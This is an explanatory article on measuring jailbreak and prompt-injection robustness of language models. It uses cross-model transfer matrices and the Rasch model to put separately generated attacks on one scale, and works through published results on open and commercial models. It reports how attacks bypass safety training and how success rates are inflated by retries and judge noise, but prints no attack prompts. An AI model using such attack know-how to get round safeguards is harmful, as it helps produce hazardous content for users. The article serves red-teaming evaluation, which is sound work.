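# Cross-model attack transfer matrices: putting attacks generated separately for each AI model on a common scale

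## Why attacks made separately for each model give scores that cannot be compared

A cross-model attack transfer matrix is a table of success rates for attacks on AI models. Each row holds the attacks that testers developed against one model, each column is a model they then tried those attacks on, and each cell gives the share that worked. Researchers build these tables because, in many safety tests, testers now search for new attacks on each model. Each model therefore faces a different test, and the scores have to be put on a common scale before they can be compared.

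Most of the models discussed here are language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them to refuse hazardous requests, and an attack is an input designed to get round that training. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, which *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines as a prompt crafted to bypass a system's safeguards and draw out content it would normally refuse to provide. Prompt injection, another common kind, hides instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page. Testers usually sum up the results as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that a human or automated judge scores as having produced the forbidden behaviour. People routinely use these rates to claim that one system is more vulnerable than another, as *Comparison requires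 valid measurement* (2026) points out, but that claim needs more support than it usually gets.

### Why testers keep writing new attacks

The simplest test gives every model the same list of attacks. Maple and colleagues ran one for MLCommons, an engineering consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. They gave eight models 264 hazardous requests, first plainly and then disguised by eleven known jailbreak techniques, and the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. But three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. This could be because they were robust, because they failed to understand the disguised requests, or because the automated judge made errors. Maple and colleagues also suggest that a model may have learned to recognise jailbreaks and refuse them regardless of the underlying request. MLCommons keeps its attack set secret, partly because anyone can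 train a model against a public list of prompts.

Fixed lists also become less useful when models get nearly everything right. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, report mean accuracy of 97.5% in one widely used set of safety tests and at least 99% in another, which leaves little besides noise to separate the models. When they generated fresh prompts, differences reappeared. In Google's Gemma-3 family, the safety score fell from 93.8% for the smallest model to 85.5% for the largest, a gap of 8.3 points, compared with 1.1 on the old tests. Tests of hacking skill also become less informative over time. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a benchmark of software flaws from 2024 that an agent takes in 2026. By then, the fixes and write-ups would be in its training data, so a high score would mostly reflect memory.

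Testers can give the same new prompts to every model, as Deniz and colleagues did. The reason to write different prompts for each model is that real attackers adapt. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, describes attack and defence as a game in which the order of moves matters. The defender usually wins if the attacker moves first, by training on the attacks, but defence becomes extremely difficult if the defender moves first and the attacker can react. A test of the second case has to let the attacker react to the particular model, so testers have people, other language models or search algorithms try one variant after another against it. *MobileJailBench* (2026), a test for AI agents that operate phones, uses feedback from earlier attempts to concentrate the search on tasks where no attack has yet succeeded. A regenerated attack is one produced by a new search of this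 kind against a single model.

When attacks are generated separately for each model, the score depends on the search for attacks as well as on the model. Suppose attacks generated for model X succeed in half of all attempts, and so do attacks generated for model Y. The two models may be equally hard to attack, or X may be easier to attack but have faced a much worse search. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends on the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling as well as on the model, so changing any of these changes the rate even if the model stays the same. In Kaur's extreme case, a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against safe and unsafe models alike, so its results give no evidence about whether the tested model is safe.

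*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes average scores on ordinary benchmarks as a function of both the benchmark and the system. With a fixed list of items, this affects comparisons little, because the benchmark's contribution is the same for every system. When attacks are generated separately for each model, the attacks and the model both vary. If each search even ran until half of its attacks worked, every model would score 50%, and the differences between models would appear only in the attacks.

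### The Rasch model, with attacks as test questions

Examiners have long faced this problem when two groups of pupils take different tests. Their standard tool is item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate pupils' abilities and the difficulty of the questions ("items") together, from one table of right and wrong answers. In the simplest of these models, which Georg Rasch proposed in 1960, the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between the pupil's ability and the item's difficulty.

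Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, carries this framework over to attacks. The attack is the item, its strength is the item's difficulty, and the model under test gets the item right by resisting. (The chapter's own formula also lets some attacks separate strong from weak models more sharply than others do. The Rasch model treats all attacks as equal in that respect.) Seen from the attacker's side, the Rasch model is

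P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(strength − resistance)))

An attack's strength and a model's resistance share one scale, measured in logits. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1−p)). A model with higher resistance is safer. When an attack's strength equals a model's resistance, the attack succeeds half the time. Each additional logit of strength multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, so an attack one logit above the model's resistance succeeds 73% of the time, and an attack two logits above it succeeds 88% of the time.

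The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. Zeileis (2024), in *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance*, notes that adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty cancels out. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and analysts fix one by convention, which leaves all comparisons unchanged.

When two models share no attacks, a second freedom appears, and it does real harm. Take any attack that testers tried on Y alone. The prediction for it depends on its strength minus Y's resistance. Now add 3 logits to Y's resistance and 3 logits to the strength of every attack aimed at Y:

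(strength + 3) − (resistance of Y + 3) = strength − resistance of Y

The predictions for both models are unchanged, but Y is now 3 logits higher relative to X. Subtracting 3 would have fitted the results equally well, so the success rates cannot show which model ranks higher. A larger test would not help, because each additional attack regenerated for Y adds another unknown strength that can shift by the same amount as Y.

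Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a manual page for software that fits these models, warns about such data, which it calls disconnected subsets. Comparisons within a subset are sound, but the program positions the subsets relative to each other using one of infinitely many solutions that fit equally well. The danger is that the output looks ordinary. In the manual's example, a student in one subset has a measure of 0.09 logits and a student in another has −0.45, but the difference of 0.54 is meaningless. In an example from another page, Winsteps' *Subset reconnection*, separate pairs of judges rate separate groups of scientists. Betty ranks highest, but we cannot determine from the ratings whether she was the most able or had the most lenient judges.

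Analysts with such data can reconnect the subsets by assumption. Winsteps suggests treating the separate tasks as equally difficult or, if the tasks were assigned at random, treating the groups of test-takers as equally able on average. For attacks, the second option would assume that the models are equally robust on average, which is what the comparison is supposed to test. Readers make the first assumption, usually without noticing, when they see two success rates from regenerated attacks and conclude that the model with the lower rate is safer. Equal search budgets make it more plausible that the two sets of attacks are equally strong, but don't guarantee it, because a search against tougher defences may produce stronger attacks.

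### Two models, four cells

Testers can replay the attacks instead of relying on an assumption. They try the attacks they found on X against Y, and the attacks they found on Y against X. Suppose the shares of successful attempts are as follows.

| Source model (attacks found on) | Tried on X | Tried on Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 20% |
| Y | 80% | 50% |

For simplicity, we assume all the attacks in a row have the same strength. The attacks made for X succeed on X half the time, so their strength equals X's resistance. They succeed on Y 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the natural logarithm of ¼ is −1.39. Their strength is therefore 1.39 logits below Y's resistance, so Y's resistance is 1.39 logits higher than X's.

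In the second row, the attacks made for Y match Y's resistance, and they succeed on X 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1, or +1.39 logits. This independent estimate again puts Y's resistance 1.39 logits above X's. The two models appeared tied at 50% because Y, the more resistant model, also faced stronger attacks.

One cross cell would have been enough to order the models. The scale has only three free quantities (two resistances and two strengths, less one because the zero is arbitrary), so the table's fourth cell can be used to check whether the scale fits. If Y's attacks had also succeeded on X only 20% of the time, the first row would put Y 1.39 logits above X and the second would put X 1.39 logits above Y. No pair of resistances could fit that table, because each set of attacks works unusually well on the model it came from, and strength and resistance cannot express an effect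 specific to one pairing of source and target. A cross cell of 0% or 100% has an infinite logit, so it gives only a bound on the gap between the models. Retries and judging errors can also shift any of the four cells.

The small table above is a transfer matrix, with source models as rows and target models as columns. Each row uses the same attacks on different targets, so differences within a row come from the targets, while each column uses different attacks on the same target. A test with regenerated attacks normally reports only the diagonal cells, where each model faces the attacks generated for it, but comparing models depends on the off-diagonal cells. Filling those takes n(n−1) replays for n models, which is 12 for four models and 90 for ten.

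Tables of this form predate chatbots and come from research on adversarial examples, which at first meant images altered so slightly that a person barely notices, but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. Goodfellow credits Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first observing, in 2013, that such images transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one classifier is likely to fool another. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) added that this happens even between models with different architectures or with no training data in common, and that the models often agree on the wrong label. To explain this, it proposed that neural networks trained on the same task all come to resemble one simple linear classifier, and so share its mistakes.

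Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, built a transferability matrix. They trained several kinds of classifier to read handwritten digits, altered digit images to fool each kind, and recorded in cell (i, j) the percentage of images made for classifier i that classifier j misread. Decision trees were the most vulnerable targets, misreading between 47.20% and 89.29% of the images depending on the source classifier. A deep neural network was the most resistant, misreading 0.82% to 38.27%. In a separate experiment on classifiers of the same kind, the researchers tuned the attacks until nearly all of them fooled the classifier they were made on. The diagonal was therefore close to 100% by design, and only the other cells were informative. In those cells, transfer exceeded 94% between logistic regression models and was at least 49% between neural networks.

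They also saw that rows are hard to compare when some attacks alter the images more than others. For the matrix across different kinds of classifier, they therefore matched the average size of the alterations, at 11.5% on a measure that adds up the changes to all the pixels. They could not adjust the method for attacking decision trees, and its alterations averaged only 1.05%, so a low success rate in that row may reflect small alterations more than poor transfer. Experimenters can at least partly control the strength of an image attack by measuring how much it changes the image. Text has no comparable measure, and Stanford AIMS Lab notes that even the set of permissible changes is harder to define for language models. Testers have to infer the strength of a text attack from how well it works on several models.

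### Linking through shared attacks or shared models

Educators call putting results from different tests on one scale linking. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) traces the problem to the Army Alpha, an intelligence test that the US military used to select recruits in the First World War. Its makers wanted several versions to prevent cheating. They assigned questions to versions at random, dropped the versions that were notably harder or easier than the others, and treated scores on the rest as interchangeable. By 1938 the SAT, the American college admissions test, had two editions a year, taken by groups of candidates who might differ in ability. Starting in 1941, the editions were connected through an anchor, a set of questions that both groups answered.

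The SAT's method can be adapted to attacks by giving every model its own regenerated attacks plus a common set of anchor attacks. The anchors show where the models stand relative to one another, and each model's position then determines the strength of the attacks that only it received. Under the Rasch model, one number is enough to put two tests on the same scale. Engelhard and Osberg, in *Constructing a Test Network with a Rasch Measurement Model*, compute it as the average difference in the shared items' difficulty between the two tests. But anchor attacks are a fixed list, and they become outdated like any other. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends combining stable anchors with refreshed items that developers have not seen, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

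Testers can also link two tests that have no items in common if the same test-takers sit both. *Common person equating with the Rasch model* (1985) did this for fourteen versions of a reading test that shared no questions. The method is burdensome in schools because children get tired and remember earlier questions, but an AI model with fixed weights has neither problem and can sit as many tests as the budget allows. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used this approach to analyse answers from more than 3,000 language models to five ordinary benchmarks. They split the questions into blocks of at least 100, estimated the difficulties in each block separately, and then aligned the blocks, which was possible because every model had answered every question. In attack testing, a fixed reference panel of models can serve as the common test-takers. Testers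 first run each new batch of regenerated attacks on the panel to measure the batch's strength, then use that measurement to interpret its success rate against the model it was made for.

A full transfer matrix contains both kinds of link, since X and Y both face X's attacks, and both sets of attacks are tried on X and Y. Not every cell is necessary, because according to *Equitable Test Equating*, a note on Rasch's method, separate tests can be analyzed together as long as some network of common candidates or common items connects them. X can therefore be compared with Z through Y. Error accumulates over long chains, and to detect it Engelhard and Osberg recommend an earlier check by the psychometrician Benjamin Wright, in which the link from the first test to the second plus the link from the second to the third should equal the direct link from the first to the third. In their network of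 school reading tests, the sum and the direct link differed by 0.139 logits for one set of three tests, which is a small gap. The same check can be applied to three AI models that have all faced each other's attacks.

### What linking takes for granted

Both kinds of link assume that attacks keep the same order of strength for every model. The Rasch model also requires the distances between attacks to stay the same, so an attack that is one logit stronger than another against X must also be one logit stronger against Y. In educational testing, this is called measurement invariance. It fails when an item is harder for one group than for another group of equal overall ability, which is called differential item functioning.

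The choice of anchor question can greatly change which questions appear to differ in difficulty between groups, as Zeileis's analysis of a mathematics exam shows. At the University of Innsbruck, 729 students took the 13-question exam in two sittings, with questions on the same topics but different in detail. To compare the sittings, Zeileis had to choose an anchor, a question assumed to be equally difficult for both groups. With the first question as the anchor, almost all the others appeared to differ in difficulty between the groups, but with the tenth, only three clearly did. Both analyses used the same answers, and changing the anchor only shifted all of one group's difficulties by the same amount relative to the other's. Zeileis trusts the tenth question because he knows from the exam paper that both groups had to solve a system of three linear equations from one template with different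 coefficients. The scores alone can't justify the choice, since an analyst needs some fair questions to find out which questions are unfair.

Anchor attacks carry the same risk. If an anchor attack leaks and Y's developer, but not X's, trains against it, the attack can fail on Y for a reason unrelated to how Y responds to other attacks. The link turns this failure into a higher estimated resistance for Y in general. It also raises the estimated strength of all Y's regenerated attacks by the same amount, so the predictions for those attacks still fit and do not reveal the error. A full matrix is less vulnerable to this because it bases the link on many attacks and shows when rows contradict each other. But even a full matrix does not help if models differ in kind. If one model resists role-play but not coded text, and another does the reverse, neither has a single resistance to estimate.

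## A worked example with four models

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) includes a transfer matrix small enough to work through by hand. It covers four models whose weights anyone can download: Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Meta's Llama 3.1-70B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The last number in each name is roughly the model's size in billions of parameters. A search program wrote new attacks for each model, aimed at the same 50 harmful goals, with up to 100 attempts per goal. An AI judge scored the responses from 0, for a full refusal, to 5, for a detailed guide that a novice could follow. On the paper's main measure, a response counts as harmful if it scored at least 4, which means nearly complete instructions.

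The own-attack results barely separate the models. The search reached 100% of the goals on Qwen 8B, Llama 70B and gpt-oss 20B, and 90% on gpt-oss 120B. Even that 10-point difference is uncertain with only 50 goals. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bar, which relies on a normal approximation, is too narrow in small tests and has zero width at a score of 100%. The 95% Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs from 93% to 100% for 50 goals out of 50 and from 79% to 96% for 45 out of 50, so the two ranges overlap.

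### From percentages to logits

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues then took the attacks they had found for each model and ran them unchanged on the other three. The table gives the share of attacks that produced a harmful response, with the logit of that share in brackets.

| Source model | Tried on Qwen 8B | Tried on gpt-oss 20B | Tried on Llama 70B | Tried on gpt-oss 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 8B | – | 16% (−1.66) | 64% (+0.58) | 2% (−3.89) |
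| gpt-oss 20B | 82% (+1.52) | – | 70% (+0.85) | 24% (−1.15) |
| Llama 70B | 92% (+2.44) | 8% (−2.44) | – | 6% (−2.75) |
| gpt-oss 120B | 70% (+0.85) | 72% (+0.94) | 46% (−0.16) | – |

The diagonal is empty. The own-attack rates of 100% and 90% can't be used there because they are the share of goals that the search reached within 100 attempts, whereas a transfer rate is the share of individual attacks that work when replayed.

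The models no longer look alike, because Qwen 8B gave harmful responses to at least 70% of the attacks from every source, and gpt-oss 120B to at most 24% from any source. The paper doesn't transform these percentages, but they are enough to estimate attack strength and model resistance separately. The Rasch model assigns one strength to each row (attack source) and one resistance to each column (target model), and it predicts the logit of each cell as the strength minus the resistance.

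No set of four strengths and four resistances matches all twelve cells exactly, so least squares finds the set that minimizes the sum of squared errors. Setting the average resistance to zero leaves seven of the eight numbers free.

The table is regular enough to solve by hand. In the least-squares solution, the predicted logits add up to the observed total in every row and every column. In the gpt-oss 120B row, the three predicted logits add up to three times the row's strength minus the resistances of the other three models. All four resistances sum to zero, so those three sum to minus the resistance of gpt-oss 120B. The row total is therefore three times the row's strength plus gpt-oss 120B's own resistance, and this must equal the observed total of 1.63.

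The gpt-oss 120B column works in a similar way. Its total, −7.80, equals the strengths of the other three rows minus three times the model's resistance. The strengths of all four rows sum to −1.63, which is a third of the total of all twelve logits, because each strength appears in three cells and the resistances cancel. This leaves two equations with two unknowns:

3 × strength + resistance = 1.63

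strength + 3 × resistance = 7.80 − 1.63 = 6.17

The solution is a resistance of 2.11 and a strength of −0.16. Repeating the calculation for the other models gives the full set.

| Model | Resistance | Strength of the attacks found on it | Plain average of its row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 8B | −1.79 | −1.06 | 27% |
| Llama 70B | −0.74 | −0.67 | 35% |
| gpt-oss 20B | +0.42 | +0.26 | 59% |
| gpt-oss 120B | +2.11 | −0.16 | 63% |

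The predicted logit is the attacks' strength minus the target model's resistance. The attacks found on gpt-oss 20B have a strength of 0.26 and Llama 70B has a resistance of −0.74, so the predicted logit is 1.00, which corresponds to a success rate of 73%. The observed rate was 70%.

The fitted resistances rank the four models in the same order as other results in the same paper. When the researchers stopped the search after ten attempts per goal, it had reached 100% of the goals on Qwen 8B, 96% on Llama 70B, 76% on gpt-oss 20B and 40% on gpt-oss 120B. Average success across five attack methods follows the same order, falling from 62.5% on Qwen 8B to 31.2% on gpt-oss 120B. A test built from a fixed list of known jailbreaks shows much less difference between the two gpt-oss models. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), their shares of safe responses on such a test differ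 by less than two percentage points in each of four categories. The fit puts them 1.69 logits apart, so the odds that any given attack succeeds are about five times higher on the smaller model.

### Why the row averages mislead

The fit ranks the attacks found on gpt-oss 20B first, although those found on gpt-oss 120B have the highest plain row average, at 63% against 59% for the 20B's. The 20B's average is lower because it includes a 24% success rate on the 120B, the hardest target in the table, where nobody replayed the 120B's own attacks. On the two models where both sets were tried, the 20B's attacks did better, by 82% to 70% on Qwen 8B and by 70% to 46% on Llama 70B.

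Dividing the row equation by three shows the size of this bias. The average logit in a row equals the attacks' strength plus a third of the source model's own resistance. This raises gpt-oss 120B's row average by 0.70 logits and lowers Qwen 8B's by 0.60, because Qwen 8B's row leaves out the easiest target, Qwen 8B itself. In a matrix of n models, the bias is the source model's resistance (measured from the average) divided by n − 1. With thirteen models it would be a twelfth of the resistance, so row averages become less biased as matrices grow.

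Psychologists' data has the same empty diagonal when they use a round-robin design to study how the members of a group treat or judge one another. Gill and Swartz (2001), in *Statistical analyses for round robin interaction data*, describe the diagonal as missing by design, since nobody interacts with themselves. Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* gives an example with six people, A to F, who each have a score towards each of the others. C and D both average 4.0 towards the other five, but the formulas that allow for the empty diagonal place D slightly lower, at −0.208 against −0.167 for C. D's average leaves out D, who receives an average of only 3.6 from the others, while C's leaves out C, who receives 3.8, so D's partners were people who tended to receive slightly higher scores.

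### Whether the 20B's attacks are really stronger

The attacks found on gpt-oss 20B have an estimated strength 0.42 logits higher than those found on gpt-oss 120B. The fit uses seven free parameters for twelve cells, which leaves five degrees of freedom for estimating the error. Its typical error is 1.36 logits, so the standard error of the difference between any two strengths is about 1.18 logits. The 0.42 gap is roughly a third of that, too small to conclude that the attacks found on gpt-oss 20B are stronger.

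Few of the other differences are statistically significant either. Differences in resistance have the same standard error, so with five degrees of freedom, a difference must exceed about 3.0 logits to be significant at the 5% level. The difference between Qwen 8B and gpt-oss 120B is large enough, at 3.90 logits, but the difference between Llama 70B and gpt-oss 120B is slightly too small, at 2.85. The two gpt-oss models differ by 1.69 logits, which is less than one and a half standard errors.

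A more generous calculation includes only the random variation in which attacks were sampled for each row. All twelve transfer rates are even percentages, which suggests 50 attacks per row. If so, the standard error of the 0.42 gap falls to about 0.31, and the gap still isn't significant.

The 0.42 is the average of three comparisons that disagree. The 20B's attacks lead by 0.67 logits on Qwen 8B and by 1.01 on Llama 70B. The third comparison is between each gpt-oss model's attacks on the other (the two crossed cells), and there the 120B's attacks lead by 0.41 after correction for the targets' resistances. On Qwen 8B and Llama 70B alone, the 20B's average lead is 0.84, with a sampling error of 0.32 or somewhat more, because the same attacks went to both models and the two results are not independent. This is decent evidence that the 20B's attacks work better on those two models, but the table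 is too small to show whether they are stronger in general.

Percentages near 0 or 100 also make the estimates less reliable. With 50 attacks, the 2% in the top right corner is a single success. One more would have moved its logit from −3.89 to −3.18, raised the estimated strength of Qwen 8B's attacks by 0.24 and lowered the estimated resistance of gpt-oss 120B by 0.18. In *Empirical logit analysis is not logistic regression*, Donnelly and Verkuilen used simulations to show that fitting logits in this way generally gives biased estimates when proportions are close to 0 or 1, especially when each proportion is based on few observations.

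They compare it with logistic regression, which is fitted to the individual successes and failures, so extreme cells influence it less. On this table, assuming rows of equal size, logistic regression keeps the four resistances in the same order and shrinks the lead of the 20B's attacks from 0.42 to about 0.35. The attacks found on Qwen 8B and Llama 70B become nearly tied for last.

### What strength and resistance leave over

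Each residual is the observed logit minus the predicted one. A positive residual means the source's attacks succeeded more often on that target than predicted from their strength and the target's resistance.

| Source model | Tried on Qwen 8B | Tried on gpt-oss 20B | Tried on Llama 70B | Tried on gpt-oss 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 8B | – | −0.18 | +0.90 | −0.72 |
| gpt-oss 20B | −0.54 | – | −0.16 | +0.69 |
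| Llama 70B | +1.32 | −1.35 | – | +0.03 |
| gpt-oss 120B | −0.78 | +1.53 | −0.74 | – |

Some of the gaps between predicted and observed success rates are large. The fit predicts that 36% of the 120B's attacks will work on gpt-oss 20B, but 72% did. It predicts 25% for Llama 70B's attacks on gpt-oss 20B, but only 8% worked.

The residuals are the matrix's only measure of pair-specific transfer, but they are an imperfect one. Psychologists have studied a version of this problem in detail. In *TripleR*, Schönbrodt, Back and Schmukle split person A's liking for person B into A's tendency to like people, B's tendency to be liked, and whatever is unique to A's liking of B. In studies of liking, the unique part accounts for 30–40% of the variation, more than either general tendency. But when each pair is measured only once, the estimate of the unique part also includes measurement error, and the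 two can't be separated.

An attack matrix is a little better off, because each cell summarises many attacks and the sampling error can be calculated. With 50 attacks per row, sampling alone would give a typical miss of about 0.5 logits, but the actual typical miss is 1.36, so sampling error doesn't explain most of the misfit. The misfit could still come from errors that affect a whole cell, such as a judge that misclassifies one kind of response. Kenny recommends measuring each pair twice or in two different ways. For attacks, that could mean using a second judge, or running a second independent search on each source model to see whether the same cells stand out.

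Strength and resistance together account for 78% of the variation in the twelve logits, but a model with this many adjustable numbers would account for about 55% of the variation even in pure noise.

The four largest positive residuals form two blocks. Transfer exceeds prediction in both directions between the gpt-oss models (+0.69 and +1.53), and in both directions between Qwen 8B and Llama 70B (+0.90 and +1.32). The gpt-oss block is unsurprising because, according to OpenAI, the two models share their basic architecture, their tokenizer (which splits text into units) and their method of safety training, so they could easily share weaknesses too. Qwen and Llama come from different companies but show as much excess transfer, which might suggest that common ancestry is not the whole explanation.

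That conclusion does not follow, because the residuals in every row and every column must sum to zero. If the gpt-oss attacks do better than predicted on each other's models, they must do worse than predicted on Qwen 8B and Llama 70B. For the Qwen and Llama columns to sum to zero, the residuals in the cells between Qwen and Llama must offset that shortfall. The gpt-oss block and the Qwen-Llama block therefore have the same total, 2.22 logits here, and their totals would be equal in any four-model matrix without a diagonal.

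A true excess of 3.3 logits in only the two gpt-oss cells would produce the same block totals as an excess of 1.7 in all four cells. So the matrix gives good evidence that pairings matter, but more models are needed to tell whether the cause lies in the gpt-oss pair, the Qwen–Llama pair or both.

The main judge, gpt-oss 120B, was also one of the four models tested. The search program used Qwen 8B to write the attacks on every model, and Qwen 8B also screened out clear refusals before responses went to the main judge. If the judge scored all gpt-oss responses too leniently, both gpt-oss models would look safer than they are. This would not create the blocks, because an error affecting a whole column is counted as part of that model's resistance.

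Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues acknowledge judge bias as a limitation and leave checks by people and other judges to future work. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that significance tests on uncorrected judge scores produce too many false positives, even when the judge agrees closely with human raters. The remedy is to have people label a sample of the responses and use those labels to correct the estimates. The standard errors above include no such correction, so they probably understate the uncertainty.

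### Forty attacks on five commercial models

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues also took 40 attacks from the gpt-oss 120B search, all with the top score of 5, and replayed them on five commercial models. The table shows 95% Wilson intervals.

| Target model | Attacks that worked | Interval | Complete refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 36 of 40 (90%) | 77–96% | 0 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 55–82% | 4 |
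| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 55–82% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 9–32% | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 7–29% | 25 |

This is a single row of a transfer matrix, so all five models faced the same attacks. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are 2.40 logits apart, with a sampling error of about 0.54. The Claude models were much harder to break with these 40 attacks.

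It is less certain that they are that much more resistant in general, because a single row can't separate a target's resistance from pair-specific transfer. As a rough guide, if pair-specific effects among the commercial models were as large as the typical miss of 1.36 logits among the four open models, two equally resistant targets would often differ by 1.9 logits in any one row. A gap of 2.40 logits is not much larger than that.

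The source was an OpenAI model, so its attacks may work unusually well on OpenAI's other models. But they also succeeded 70% of the time against Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which counts somewhat against this explanation. A row of attacks found on a Claude model would be more informative. It might look quite different, because *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found in a much larger matrix that attacks from more robust models transfer more widely.

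*JailBound* (2026) reports another single row with a similar shape. Attacks developed on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B worked 60.6% of the time on a newer Qwen model, 29.5% on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and much less often on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer Qwen may be easy to attack in general, or it may share weaknesses with its predecessor, and one row is not enough to tell which. *JailBound* lists model size, safety training, and the filters that providers run around their models as possible reasons for the weak transfer to commercial models. Testing a model through a provider's interface measures the whole product, so a low transfer rate does not show which part stopped the attack.

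Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues more confidently attribute the gap to Anthropic's safety training, and they take the similar scores of Opus and the smaller Sonnet as a sign that training matters more than size. But 7 successes against 6 is weak evidence that the two models are equally robust, because the intervals allow a sizeable difference in either direction. The researchers also say they saw the same pattern in the gpt-oss pair, but in their results the larger gpt-oss model was more robust.

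The commercial models also can't be placed on the same scale as the open ones. The 120B's attacks worked 46% of the time on Llama 70B and 70% of the time on GPT-5, which would make GPT-5 the easier target if the two sets of attacks were equally strong. But the researchers chose the 40 attacks used on GPT-5 for their top scores, so that set is probably stronger than the full row used on Llama 70B. The search had also reached a top score on only 36 of the 50 goals, so if the 40 attacks all come from that run, some goals supplied more than one. Replaying the same 40 attacks on Qwen 8B, Llama 70B and gpt-oss 20B would take 120 more runs and would make them anchor attacks connecting the two groups of models.

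## Three things that distort a transfer rate: retries, judging and a model's own attacks

The fit to the four-model matrix used every percentage as reported. But each percentage also depends on how many tries each attack got and how the judge scored the responses. When a model is tested on attacks generated for it, the percentage also depends on how testers picked those attacks. Any of these factors can shift a percentage by as much as the differences between models that the matrix is supposed to measure.

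### Retries

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability is defined only once testers have said what counts as success, which harmful goals they are sampling from and what the attacker may do. Comparing two success rates makes sense if both accurately estimate the same kind of probability. In many published comparisons, the rates estimate different things, which Chouldechova and colleagues liken to comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

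One paper reported success rates of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one, both against Meta's Llama 2 13B. The older method got one response per request. The new one got 392, because its inventors sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings and had a scoring model pick the most promising one. If every response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one in 392 is harmful is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The 58-point gap is therefore weak evidence that the new method is better.

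Retries can produce a high success rate even without an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a high temperature (the setting for how random a model's output is). For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. The best attack method in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model and requests, although with a different judge.

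Counting the best of several tries also breaks the additive logit model. Write x for an attack's strength minus a model's resistance. With one try, the odds of success are eˣ, so the logit is simply x. If an attack gets K independent tries and one success is enough, the odds become

(1 + eˣ)ᴷ − 1

For a weak attack, this is close to K·eˣ, so the logit is about x + ln K. Every cell shifts by the same amount, which leaves the differences between models unchanged. For a strong attack, the logit is closer to K·x, which multiplies the differences between models by up to K. The table shows what happens with ten tries when model B is one logit more resistant than model A.

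| Attack | One try: A | One try: B | Gap in logits | Best of ten: A | Best of ten: B | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (4 logits below A's resistance) | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.00 | 17% | 6.5% | 1.05 |
| Strong (equal to A's resistance) | 50% | 27% | 1.00 | 99.9% | 95.6% | 3.84 |

No single difference in resistance fits both best-of-ten gaps. An additive fit to those four cells would leave residuals of about 0.7 logits, which would look like pair-specific transfer even though the example contains none.

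Analysts can't always correct for retries afterwards, because a cell averages over attacks with different chances of success. Suppose two sets of attacks both succeed on 10% of single tries. In one set, every attack works 10% of the time. In the other, a tenth of the attacks always work and the rest never do. After ten tries, the success rates are 65% and 10%. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this by estimating how widely the chances vary. From 100 tries, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that attack success rises quickly with more tries on some models that look robust in ordinary tests.

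Results vary from run to run even when every attack gets the same number of tries. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), at Qualcomm, ran four attack methods against five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Changing the random seed moved most success rates by no more than 20 percentage points. One moved by 50 points, but that test had only ten requests, so each changed result moved the rate by 10 points.

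The judge adds noise too. When an attack had to be judged harmful ten times in a row to count as a success, instead of once, the success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all eleven set-ups. The drop vanished when the judge's temperature was set to zero, so it came from randomness in the verdicts. The largest effect was on a method whose ten-verdict success rate was 86% with the judge at temperature 0 and 32% at temperature 1.

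Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that single verdicts overstate success. That is fair if the question is how many attacks work every time, but requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row doesn't measure the average rate. A response judged harmful 90% of the time gets ten harmful verdicts in a row only 35% of the time. A transfer matrix needs the plain average over repeated runs, because that estimates the probability in the logit model.

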